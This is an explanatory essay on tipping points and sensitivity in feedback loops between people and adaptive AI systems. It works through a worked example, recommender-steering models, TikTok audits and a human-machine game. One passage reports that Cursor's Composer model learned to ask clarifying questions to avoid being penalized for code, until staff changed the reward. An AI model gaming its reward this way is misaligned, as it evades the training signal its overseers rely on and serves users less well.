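# Tipping points in feedback loops between people and adaptive AI systems, and how sensitive the outcomes are

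## Feedback loops, tipping points and sensitivity

In a feedback loop between people and an adaptive AI system, the system learns from people's behaviour and its outputs then change that behaviour. A film recommender that learns from clicks is part of such a loop, as is a chatbot whose maker retrains it on users' reactions. Often the loop settles down, and a small change in its set-up only slightly changes where it settles. Sometimes, though, a small change makes the long-run outcome quite different, and people then speak of a tipping point. The idea comes from mathematics, and ecologists and climate scientists used it to study murky lakes and ocean currents long before chatbots became a concern.

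Code completion is an everyday case. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions. In a simplified version of the scheme, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion, so a suggestion raises the expected reward only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next. A model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

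Users also change as they work with AI systems. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a February 2026 study by the AI company Anthropic of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving its steps in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5%, so they hadn't simply stopped watching. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of logs from 400 developers who used AI tools and 400 who didn't. The AI users wrote substantially more code and also deleted significantly more, but the 62 professionals who answered a separate survey noticed little change in how they worked, apart from getting more done. In *Cracking CodeWhisperer*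 (2025), programmers kept a growing share of the code an assistant offered them, but their tasks also got harder during the study, which might explain the trend by itself.

The same things happen outside coding. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece with an AI assistant, and analysed logs of 1,291 such sessions. Judging the AI's suggestions had become a central part of writing. The suggested ideas set the direction that writers then elaborated, but the writers felt in full control throughout.

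When a user and an assistant adapt to each other, neither is the same at interaction 500 as at interaction 10, according to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026). Very few studies have measured both sides of this change at once. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of the field, counts eight works in which the AI adapts to people, twelve in which people adapt to the AI, and seven in which both adapt. Almost none of that literature measures whether the loop as a whole improves over time, so much of what can be said about the long run depends on modelling.

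### A worked example

Let x be the share of people in some profession who still do a task themselves instead of handing it to an assistant. Each round (a month, say) the share changes by this rule:

x(next) = x² / (x² + a²)

The idea behind the rule is that when many people do the task themselves, a newcomer has colleagues to learn from and the assistant gets few acceptances to train on, so the habit continues. When few do, the habit declines and the assistant improves. The number a represents how strongly the assistant attracts people. If x equals a, exactly half the people will do the task themselves next round, so with a larger a, more people must be doing the task themselves for the habit to survive. Nobody has fitted this rule to real people, but it is simple enough to check with a pocket calculator.

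A steady state is a state of the loop that stays the same from one round to the next. Here that means x(next) = x, which holds at x = 0 and wherever x² − x + a² = 0, that is, at x = (1 ± √(1 − 4a²))/2. With a = 0.49, the steady states are 0, about 0.40 and about 0.60.

The steady states at 0.40 and 0.60 behave differently. A loop that starts at 0.55 moves to 0.558 and continues up to 0.60, while one that starts at 0.39 moves to 0.388 and continues down to zero. A steady state is stable if the loop returns to it after a small push, and unstable if the loop moves further away. The slope of the rule at the steady state determines which, because each round multiplies a small gap from the steady state by that slope. For the two nonzero states, the slope is 2(1 − x). At 0.60 it is 0.8, so the gap shrinks by a fifth each round, and at 0.40 it is 1.2, so the gap grows by a fifth. At x = 0 the slope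 is zero, so that state is very stable.

Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, call this multiplier the loop gain. A gain above 1 makes a change self-propelling, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and squeals. Products can also go through periods of self-propelling change. Cursor's larger coding model, Composer, learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, because it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, write that nothing in the reward reversed this incentive, so the editing rate would have dropped steeply without intervention. Staff saw the editing rate falling in their monitoring and changed the reward.

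The basin of attraction of a steady state is the set of starting points from which the loop ends at that state. With a = 0.49, the unstable state at 0.4005 separates two basins. The loop ends at 0.60 from any starting share above it and at zero from any starting share below it.

The quantity a is a control parameter, which stays fixed within a run and shapes the long-run outcome. Suppose the assistant gets slightly better and a rises from 0.49 to 0.51. As a rises, the two nonzero steady states move toward each other and meet at x = 0.50 when a reaches 0.50. Above that value they disappear, because the square root has no real value. Only the steady state at zero remains, so an increase of 0.02 in a reduces the long-run share from 60% to zero.

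You would not know it from the first few months. The table follows the share from 0.60 with a = 0.51. The last column gives the value below which somebody would have to bring a, at that moment, for the habit to recover. (The condition is a² < x(1 − x) once x is under one half.)

| Round | Share x | Recovery needs a below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.5000 |
| 5 | 0.527 | 0.5000 |
| 10 | 0.476 | 0.4994 |
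| 15 | 0.415 | 0.4928 |
| 16 | 0.399 | 0.4897 |
| 20 | 0.293 | 0.4550 |
| 22 | 0.191 | 0.3930 |
| 25 | 0.011 | 0.1064 |

The share takes sixteen rounds to lose its first 20 percentage points and nine to lose the other 40. The early decline slows from 1.9 points in the first round to 1.0 in the ninth because the share is passing the level where the steady states used to be. After that, it falls faster. An analyst with nine months of data would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the share was levelling off near one half.

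Mathematicians call this bottleneck a ghost. Koch and Nandan (2026), in *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems*, describe it as the remnant of a vanished steady state and point to observations consistent with ghosts in shallow lakes, neurons and cells. Canela, Alsedà and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical mechanism behind ghosts unveiled in a map complexification*, study an ecological map with the same layout, in which zero is stable and two other steady states collide as habitat disappears. They show that the delay scales as the inverse square root of the distance past the threshold, so a system looks fine for longer when it has only just crossed. In the worked map, setting a to 0.501 instead of 0.51 stretches the collapse from 25 rounds to about 90.

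If the profession returns a to 0.49 at round 15, the share is 0.4005, still just above the border, and it climbs back to 0.60. At round 16 the same change fails and the share falls to zero, although two thirds of the people who originally did the work themselves still do. By round 25, a would have to be lowered to about 0.10 for the share to recover. This is hysteresis, the failure of an outcome to return when the control parameter goes back to its old value. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) uses the phrase "points of no return" for moments like round 16, after which a reversal comes too late.

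### Four things that people call tipping

A tipping point is a value of a control parameter, or of the system's own state, past which the loop heads for a qualitatively different long-run outcome. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three mechanisms for passing such a value, called bifurcation-induced, noise-induced and rate-induced tipping. In everyday usage, the term also covers a response that is merely steep, which is not tipping.

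In bifurcation-induced tipping, a parameter moves until the steady state loses its stability or disappears, as happened when a passed 0.50. In data this looks like a decline that affects every group exposed to the new conditions, regardless of chance differences between them, and that continues after the old conditions return. Recovery from disturbances may also slow beforehand, and most early-warning signals are based on this slowing. At a = 0.40, the upper steady state is at 0.80 and a disturbance shrinks by 60% per round, whereas at a = 0.49 it shrinks by only 20%.

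Noise-induced tipping needs no change in the parameter. If a stays at 0.49 and a free trial of the assistant lowers the share from 0.60 to 0.39 for one month, the share still drifts to zero after the trial ends, because the shock moved it across the border between the basins. The shock needed gets smaller as a rises. The border lies 60 points below the stable state at a = 0.40, 20 points below at 0.49, and only 6 below at 0.499. A drifting parameter may therefore never reach its threshold and still bring the system so close to the border that an ordinary shock tips it.

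If the shocks are small and frequent, and people sometimes drift back as well, the pattern in data is distinctive. Ma, Sudakow and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of feedback Ising model*, analyse models from the physics of magnets in which many two-state units influence one another. When two stable states exist, the distribution of outcomes has two peaks. The system spends nearly all its time close to one peak or the other and makes rare jumps between them, and the typical wait for a jump grows exponentially with the number of units. If people were anything like those units, a team of five could abandon a skill by chance while a whole profession practically never would. (The worked map is less forgiving, since with a share of exactly zero nobody is left to restart the habit.)

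Rate-induced tipping depends on how fast a parameter changes. *Rate-induced Tipping in Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (Kiers, 2019) compares it to pulling a tablecloth from under dishes, which move with the cloth if it is pulled slowly but stay on the table if it is pulled the same distance quickly. The worked map can't tip this way while a stays below 0.50, because any share above one half then stays above one half, however abruptly a changes. In a different example, an assistant's behaviour shifts with every update, and between updates users close a fifth of the gap between the assistant and their own habits. They give up on it if the gap ever exceeds 10 units. If the assistant moves 15 units in fifteen updates of one unit each, the gap never reaches 5. If it moves the same 15 units in five updates of three units each, the gap after each update is 3, 5.4, 7.3, 8.9 and 10.1, so all the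 users give up after the fifth.

The arithmetic is a step-by-step version of what Ashwin and colleagues call a tipping radius. A system following a steadily moving target lags behind it by a distance equal to the target's speed divided by the system's recovery rate, and it tips when that lag exceeds the radius. Evidence of this would be two rollouts at different speeds that start and end with the same versions but have different outcomes. A company that always ships at the same speed will never see this difference. It also can't rely on slowing recovery as a warning, since Abrams and colleagues note that this slowing comes before a bifurcation but not before rate-induced or noise-induced tipping.

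That leaves steepness. A gradual response is a long-run outcome that changes continuously with the control parameter, however steeply, and it is easy to mistake one for a tipping point. Alter the worked map so that 15% of people do the task themselves come what may, and the old rule applies to the other 85%:

x(next) = 0.15 + 0.85 · x² / (x² + a²)

The share settles at 0.60 when a is about 0.57 and at 0.30 when a is about 0.65, so raising a by about one seventh halves the share. The steady share falls continuously between these values, although the drop would look discontinuous on a coarse chart. Each a now has exactly one steady state, and lowering a again brings people back along the same path. Some algebra shows that the jump disappears for every a once the diehards make up more than one ninth of the population. Whether this loop has a tipping point therefore depends on the size of a minority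 that a survey could easily miss.

Distinguishing a tipping point from a steep but reversible response requires either raising the parameter and lowering it again to see whether the outcomes retrace their path, or finding groups that live under identical conditions but remain stable at different levels. A single steep curve is weak evidence of tipping. Abrams and colleagues require an amplifying feedback, a threshold and persistence, so they exclude the spread of smartphones, which had network effects and lock-in but no sharp threshold. Slow change makes tipping harder to identify. A share that lingers at 0.48 because of a ghost, the remnant of an equilibrium that no longer exists, looks like a stable intermediate outcome until someone observes it long enough to see it fall.

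### Starting points and the parameters that matter most

Sensitivity is the broader notion. An outcome is sensitive if a small change in a parameter or the starting point changes it a lot. With a = 0.49, a profession that starts at a share of 0.400 ends at zero, and one that starts at 0.401 ends at 0.60. The gap between them grows by about a fifth per round, so after a year of monthly rounds it is still under one percentage point, too small to notice. In data on such a system, near-identical groups under identical conditions would diverge slowly, and the group that ends up ahead would have led from the start. This would distinguish sensitivity from noise, where the lead can switch between groups.

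Farahbakhsh, Bauch and Anand (2024), in *Tipping points in coupled human–environment system models*, review models in which people's behaviour and an ecosystem or climate affect each other. Where the feedback is self-correcting (pollution rises, people worry, pollution falls), the system reaches the same end state wherever it starts. With strong pressure to conform to the majority, the end state depends on the starting point. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fractals in rate-induced tipping*, show that the boundary between runs that tip and runs that don't can be a fractal, broken up at every scale, even in a rule with a single variable. Near such a boundary, measuring the starting point more precisely does very little to help predict whether a run will tip.

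In the worked map, everything depended on a, which combines all the reasons a person might rely on an assistant. Models of people and AI systems replace it with more specific parameters, three of which are common. Patience, or the effective horizon, is how many future steps a user takes into account. It is written 1/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before it (γ = 0.9 gives ten steps, γ = 0.99 a hundred). Signal cost is what a user gives up to tell the system something, such as an extra click. Adaptation speed is how far a system moves toward new data at each update, or how often it retrains. Cursor Tab retrains every couple of hours, and most language models every few months.

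Human–environment models suggest that it may be hard to predict which way each of these pushes the outcome. Those models include close relatives of two of them, the cost of behaving sustainably and the speed of social change. Lowering the cost mostly helps, but the effect of speed is less consistent. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that faster social change led to collapse in models where people harvest a resource such as fish or timber, while in models where people pollute, the effect varied from one model to the next.

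## A user trying to steer a recommender: patience and the cost of a click

Two of these parameters, patience and signal cost, together affect whether it is worthwhile for people to teach a recommender what to show them. Somebody who plays music from an app while working may keep getting songs by a favourite singer, which are enjoyable but distracting. Skipping them may teach the app to play something calmer, though the listener gives up some enjoyment now. Pressing a "not interested" button may teach it faster, but takes the effort of a click. A recent model gives exact thresholds for how patient the listener has to be, and how little effort the click has to take, for teaching the app to be worthwhile.

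### Users with two minds

What people do in the app can be a poor guide to what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the user of an online platform to a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl may make things worse, although refilling a salad bowl would be fine.

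The model splits the user into two decision-makers. The impulsive "system 1" reacts only to the current item, such as a post or video. With probability p the item appeals to system 1, and the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the deliberate "system 2" decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking into account what system 1 will do there. The average item is worth v to system 2, while the same time spent elsewhere would be worth W. After each item, system 2 wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.

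From this set-up, the expected net value of a session to system 2 is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

The first part comes from the items that system 2 wanted, and the second from the items that system 1 adds afterwards. For example, if v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, system 2 wants ten items on average and gains 5 from them. At p = 0.5, system 1 adds one item, so the session has 11 items and a net value of 4. At p = 0.8, it adds four, so the session has 14 items and a net value of 1. At p = 0.83, the session has nearly 15 items and a net value of about 0.1. When p is above 5/6, the net value is negative and system 2 stops opening the app.

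A platform that tracked session length would see it climb from 11 items to almost 15 and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues describe such users as going "cold turkey" and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. So p is a control parameter with a tipping point. There is no hysteresis, because a user who repeats the calculation will come back once p falls.

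Longer sessions can also benefit system 2, if q rises because the content has improved. The platform can't tell the two cases apart from session length alone, so in this model it can go wrong even though it only aims to make users happy.

### The game between users and the algorithm

Kleinberg's user can stay or leave but cannot change what the platform offers. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) also divides the user into systems 1 and 2, but lets the user influence what the platform offers. At each step the algorithm recommends an item. System 2 decides whether to engage with it, and if it does, system 1 decides for how long. The user gets a reward r from engaging, however long it lasts. The algorithm's payoff is the length of the engagement, which averages 1/α for an item that users drop at rate α.

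Of the two items, a is tempting and holds everybody's attention for longer, but some users get a higher reward from b. Shirali's example is the music app, where a is the singer and b is calm music. Workers are the people who want calm music, and fans are the people who really do want the singer. The same person can be a worker in the morning and a fan in the evening, but their intention stays fixed within a session. Suppose a holds people for 10 minutes on average and b for 8, and a worker gets a reward of 1 from b and 0.9 from a.

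If workers accept whatever comes, the algorithm will play them the singer rather than calm music, because the singer brings in 10 minutes and calm music only 8. To change that, they must accept the singer less than 80% of the time, because 80% of 10 minutes is 8. In general, the acceptance rate has to be below the smaller number of minutes divided by the larger.

The game has the form that economists call a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds as well as it can. Here the users lead. Each kind of user commits to how often they will accept each item, and the algorithm, which has seen the behaviour of huge numbers of people, knows these habits. It doesn't know which kind of user has just opened the app. It starts from the shares of workers and fans in the population and updates its estimate after every acceptance or refusal. (Researchers more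 often put the platform in the lead, as when a bank publishes its lending criteria and applicants adjust to them.)

Shirali proves that the algorithm's best response works like a weighted vote. Each kind of user counts for a or b in proportion to their share of the population and the engagement at stake. Suppose the algorithm looks only one step ahead and fans accept everything. Each fan counts for a with a weight of 2, the difference between 10 minutes and 8, while a worker who always refuses a counts for b with a weight of 8. Workers win the vote if they make up at least 20% of users. The algorithm then opens every session with calm music, so the workers never have to carry out their threat to refuse the singer.

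If workers are fewer than that, no acceptance rate they could choose would make the algorithm open with b. Shirali calls the set of acceptance rates that would work the "steerable set", which in this case is empty. How hard it is to steer also depends heavily on what other people do. Fans can empty the set by refusing calm music in turn, because each of them then has a weight of 10 and workers would need to be 56% of the users.

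*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about minorities using a different model. In this model, the recommender explores little, the majority of users like popular items, and a minority like niche ones. The system learns the majority's tastes well and may learn nothing about the minority's, so it recommends popular items to people who don't like them. One remedy is for majority users to deliberately rate niche items highly, which under some conditions makes some users better off and nobody worse off.

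### How much patience steering takes

When the steerable set is empty, every session opens with a, and workers have to show each time that they are not fans. A worker who accepts gets 0.9 at every step. A worker who refuses gets nothing at the first step, but fans never refuse the singer, so the refusal identifies the user as a worker and the algorithm plays calm music from then on. A worker who refuses therefore gives up r(a) once to gain r(b) − r(a) at every later step.

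For a user with discount factor γ, all the later steps together count for γ/(1 − γ) steps, which is the effective horizon minus one. Refusing is worthwhile if

(horizon − 1) · (r(b) − r(a)) > r(a)

and this rearranges to

horizon > r(b)/(r(b) − r(a))

With rewards of 1 for calm music and 0.9 for the singer, the worker gains by refusing the singer only if the horizon is longer than 10 steps. With a horizon of 9, the future gain is 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, which is less than the 0.9 the worker would give up now, so the worker listens to the singer for the whole session. With a horizon of 11, the future gain is 1.0, so the worker refuses once and gets calm music from the second step on. If the reward for the singer is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the threshold is 20 steps.

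The formula can also be read in terms of session length. A perfectly patient worker who knows that the session will last N steps gets 0.9N by accepting and N − 1 by refusing, so refusing is better only if N is above 10. Someone who opens the app for half a dozen recommendations has no reason to steer, however patient they are. A step can also be long, as in Shirali's example, where it covers everything the app plays automatically until the listener next makes a choice.

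This jump happens because the worker switches between two plans that the worker considers equally good exactly at the threshold, not because a steady state disappears, as in the previous section's worked example. If the worker becomes more patient, the algorithm follows after one refusal, so there is no hysteresis and no point of no return. In a population with different horizons, people would switch at different points and the total would change more smoothly.

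Oddly, the patience required grows as the loss per step shrinks, because it equals r(b) divided by that loss. The table shows this for r(b) = 1. Its last column is for an app with a button, described next.

| Reward from a | Loss per step from staying with a | Horizon needed by refusing | Horizon needed with a click that costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 5 | 2.1 |
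| 0.90 | 0.10 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 20 | 5.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 25.8 |

When a is half as good as b, nearly anyone who thinks ahead at all will steer. The threshold of 100 steps, which is further than most people would look ahead, applies where failing to steer loses 1% of the reward. A user with a horizon of 10 steps never gets stuck with an item that means giving up more than a tenth of the reward they could have had. The threshold is also most sensitive to r(a) where steering gains the least. At the bottom of the table, raising r(a) by 0.04 moves the threshold from 20 steps to 100, while the same change near the top hardly affects it.

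Small losses add up over 1,000 steps, with the worker with a horizon of 9 collecting a total reward of 900 and the one with a horizon of 11 collecting 999. Shirali expresses this as regret, the total reward a user forgoes compared with a perfectly patient one. Regret grows with every step when the user's horizon is below the threshold, but stays constant when it is above.

The stakes look so modest partly because system 2 decides first on every item. If a were harmful, with a reward below zero, system 2 would refuse it at once and no patience would be needed. The model therefore leaves out items that people open against their own better judgement, and a recommender may well do most damage through those.

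### Adding a button

A worker who refuses the singer to send the algorithm a signal loses the whole reward from a. Shirali therefore adds a button that the user can press at a loss of c. Pressing it brings no direct benefit, but the algorithm receives the click as input. The user can now signal "this isn't for me" and still listen to most of what comes on.

With the button, a sufficiently patient worker clicks whenever a comes on and accepts a just under a fraction α(a)/α(b) of the time, which is 80% in the example. The worker must still refuse a occasionally, because otherwise a would remain the more profitable item and the algorithm would gain nothing by acting on the click. If the click costs 0.05, the worker expects about 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.67 from the first step and gets calm music afterwards. This sacrifices 0.23 compared with simply accepting the singer, whereas the sacrifice without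 the button is 0.90.

At a gain of 0.1 per step, it takes 2.3 later steps to recover 0.23, so the critical horizon is 3.3 where it used to be 10. The general formula is

horizon > (r(b) − r(a) · α(a)/α(b) + c)/(r(b) − r(a))

and with these numbers it gives (1 − 0.72 + 0.05)/0.1 = 3.3. The formula holds only if c is below r(a) · α(a)/α(b), or 0.72 here. A more expensive click would be worse than refusing outright, so nobody would use it. At exactly 0.72 the formula gives 10, the same horizon as without a button, as it should.

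The cost of the click now has a threshold too. A worker with a horizon of 5 values the future gain at 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. The occasional refusals reduce this by 0.18, so the worker clicks only if the cost is below 0.22. At a cost of 0.21, the worker presses the button and hears calm music for the rest of the session. At 0.23, the worker doesn't press it and hears the singer throughout. A designer could push a user past this threshold by moving the button from the main screen into a menu, without changing the algorithm.

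Even a click cost of zero (c = 0) would not help everyone, because the refusals keep the critical horizon at 2.8. Between c = 0 and c = 0.72, the critical horizon rises by one step for every 0.1 added to c. The patience a user needs therefore rises gradually with the cost of a click, even though any given user's outcome changes abruptly.

### Relaxing the assumptions

These thresholds are precise because the model assumes a lot. It contains no data, and the rewards and costs above are only illustrations. It also assumes that users know exactly what each item is worth to them. Near the threshold this is a strong assumption, because a user who believes a is worth 0.85 when it is really worth 0.95 will think a horizon of 7 is enough when it takes 20.

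The algorithm's information about users matters even more. It has a model of how each kind of user behaves, so it can identify a worker from one refusal or click. Real refusals are ambiguous, because people also skip songs when the phone rings. Suppose the algorithm needed ten refusals before it switched. The worker would then choose between getting 0.9 at every step and getting nothing for ten steps, then 1 at every step after that. The horizon needed to make refusing worthwhile would rise from 10 steps to about 95. If the algorithm instead needed ten clicks at 0.05 each, and the worker again accepted *a* about 80% of the time, the horizon would rise from 3.3 steps to about 28. Adaptation speed would therefore matter as much as patience or the click, but Shirali's model leaves it out by having the algorithm respond perfectly.

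Having only two items also makes the algorithm easy to teach. If the user doesn't want a, the algorithm can only switch to b, which is what the user wants. With thousands of items, the algorithm learns little from a refusal about what to recommend instead. Shirali notes that the model has no content creators, who may decide what to produce based on what the algorithm promotes. If calm music is rarely recommended, musicians may stop making it, and then even a patient listener would have none to steer the algorithm towards.

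Despite all this, it might still be true that sending a clear signal that takes little effort requires less patience than giving up the content itself. This matters in practice only if people think about their future recommendations and recommenders respond to the button.

### Whether people plan ahead

People seem to think about future recommendations. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and recruited 750 people online to use it, of whom 657 remained after exclusions. Each listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random whatever the participants did, so any difference in behaviour had to come from their beliefs about the algorithm.

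The researchers varied two beliefs. They told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. They gave the rest no information. Participants who believed ratings mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who believed listening time mattered.

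The promise of recommendations comes closest to a test of patience, since it gives people a reason to think beyond the current song. Those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more ratings and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. They also listened to each song for less time on average, so they may have been giving up some enjoyment to provide more feedback. The effect on ratings was larger among people who used music recommenders more than once a week (4.7 extra ratings, against 1.5 for the others), who stand to gain most from better recommendations.

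Two results are hard to explain if participants were only obliging the experimenter, for example by clicking on likes because the experimenter had mentioned them. Participants who had heard about listening time gave 3.0 fewer ratings than those who had heard nothing, although their instructions didn't mention ratings. The promise of recommendations also raised the use of other controls, such as pause and rewind, which no instruction had mentioned.

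However, the experiment doesn't test Shirali's threshold. It reported averages for only two situations, with and without future recommendations, so it can't show whether individuals switch abruptly at some horizon. Cen and colleagues also didn't measure whether the extra effort would have improved anyone's recommendations.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mostly self-reported. In a survey after the experiment, about 47% of participants described adapting their behaviour to influence an algorithm, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. The 47% is a rough figure because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, and the result had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between sessions. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated to get more punk. Others browsed in private mode or kept several accounts. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reviews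 earlier research describing TikTok users who chose whom to follow and what to share partly to make their feeds match their identities.

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed 100 American TikTok users, who were older than TikTok users generally. Nearly 60% said they did things to shape their future feed. Of all respondents, 21% made sure to watch what they wanted more of, and 17% relied on likes, follows and other explicit feedback. When asked about a private mode that would leave recommendations unaffected, 28 people said they would use TikTok differently. Some would watch videos they now avoided because they didn't want them to "clog" their feed. These people were already giving up videos they would have enjoyed in order to steer their recommendations.

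Steering can also be wasteful when everybody does it. Haupt and colleagues analyse a game in which the platform moves first and users then choose what to watch, taking into account how their choices will affect later recommendations. Members of a minority watch more of their group's typical content than they want, and may avoid mainstream content they like, because watching it would make them look like the majority. Once some members exaggerate, the platform comes to expect it, and a member who behaves naturally is harder to recognise as part of the minority. In one of their examples, showing everyone mainstream content would have left all users almost as well off as perfect personalisation, without anyone having to pretend.

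One remedy they propose is an automatic private mode for content that nearly everybody likes. The platform would promise to ignore whether users watch it, so they could enjoy it without sending the platform a signal. Shirali's button also separates watching from signalling, by letting users send a signal while they keep watching.

### Whether the buttons work

On TikTok, the "Not Interested" button does seem to have an effect. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran automated accounts on simulated phones. They trained an account to look interested in cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied its viewing history to fresh accounts so they could test different treatments on identical accounts. Training was fast. An account watched 25 videos from a search for cooking, then every cooking video among the next 200 that TikTok recommended. Cooking videos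 made up 44.5% of those 200, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything.

They then compared ways of signalling disinterest over the next 200 videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them as "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no trained interest. In 15 further runs across the three topics, the button reduced unwanted videos significantly more than skipping did in 10, with no clear difference in the other 5.

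This experiment is more relevant to Shirali's model because the accounts that used the button watched each unwanted video before pressing it. TikTok therefore received signs of both interest and disinterest in the same video, and the click outweighed the viewing. The worker in the model behaves similarly: he mostly listens to the singer and makes the effort to click.

Users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold a video to find the button, and Kaplan and colleagues point out that some may not know it exists. Those users can only skip videos. The study didn't vary how hard the button is to reach, so it can't show whether use would jump or rise gradually if TikTok moved the button to the main screen. The study's bots also pressed it more persistently than most people would.

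The researchers then had some of the accounts start watching the topic again. Among accounts that had only skipped, the topic came back in 11 of 15 runs, meaning they received significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping. Among accounts that had used the button, it came back in 5 of 15. The button's effect lasted longer, perhaps partly because an account that hardly ever receives cooking videos has few chances to watch one. Whether a lasting effect is good depends on the user. A feed that brings a topic back after a few views is a serious problem for someone trying to avoid sports betting, but useful for someone who has taken up cooking again.

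Real users often report that the button doesn't work, and Kaplan and colleagues don't think their results prove these users wrong. A fall from 30% to 5% is large, but a person who asked never to see a topic again will still see it in one video out of 20. Real accounts also send many other signals, such as likes and follows, and may have years of history, while the bots had a few hundred videos.

Such findings may go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran earlier tests of TikTok after three years and got substantially different results. Watching a video had the strongest effect on later recommendations, and the effect was larger when the account watched for longer or repeatedly. Data obtained from TikTok under European privacy law also suggested that in some tests the recommender may not have counted explicit actions at all. If that happens to real users,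 their effort in clicking has no effect. Shirali's model excludes this possibility because it assumes the algorithm always registers the click.

Recommenders also respond to signals that nobody meant to send. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized field experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a socially beneficial purpose. The campaign changed what users did for a few weeks. The recommender treated the new behaviour as evidence of their tastes and kept basing recommendations on it, and engagement remained higher after the campaign ended. In Shirali's model, a temporary disturbance would have no lasting effect, because users' tastes and habits are common knowledge.

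## People playing against a machine that adapts at different speeds

Users lead in Shirali's model because the algorithm responds to their habits perfectly and at once. Real systems take time to respond, and the user may lose the lead if the response is slow. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) tested this with a simple computer game in three experiments, each with 20 people. Their paper, *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, appeared in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025.

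Participants moved a mouse, or a finger on a touchscreen, from side to side and tried to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar's height depended on their own position, h, which ran from −1 at the left edge to +1 at the right. It also depended on a number m, which a machine controlled and the participants couldn't see. The machine had its own cost to minimise. The two cost functions were

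person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

and the bar's height was the square root of the person's cost, which made small differences easier to see.

The person would do best at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine at h = 0 and m = 0, but neither side controls both numbers. Game theory predicts different compromises depending on how the two sides adapt. The table lists the positions Chasnov and colleagues calculated and the costs that follow from the formulas.

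| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations equilibrium | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can lower its cost by changing only its own action. At the Stackelberg equilibrium, the person chooses the best action given how the machine will respond to it. The conjectural variations equilibrium is explained below.

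### Seven speeds

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent, which means that it repeatedly took a step in the direction that lowered its cost. With this cost function, the step is

m(next) = m + α(h − m)

so the machine simply follows the person, closing a fraction α of the gap at each update. The researchers tested seven values of α: 0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Each participant played for 40 seconds at each speed, twice, in random order.

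At the slowest speed, people's positions differed significantly from the Stackelberg equilibrium but not from the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest speed, it was the other way round. The machine's cost is the same at both equilibria, so in theory the faster machine benefits only the person, whose bar is about a quarter shorter.

At one extreme, when α is 0, the machine stays at −0.2 whatever the person does, and the person's best position, m/3 − 2/15, is also −0.2. At the other, when α is 1, the machine copies the person almost instantly, so m = h and the person's cost becomes 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2. The person can find this position by moving the mouse and watching the bar, without knowing that a machine is following, because the bar already reflects the machine's response.

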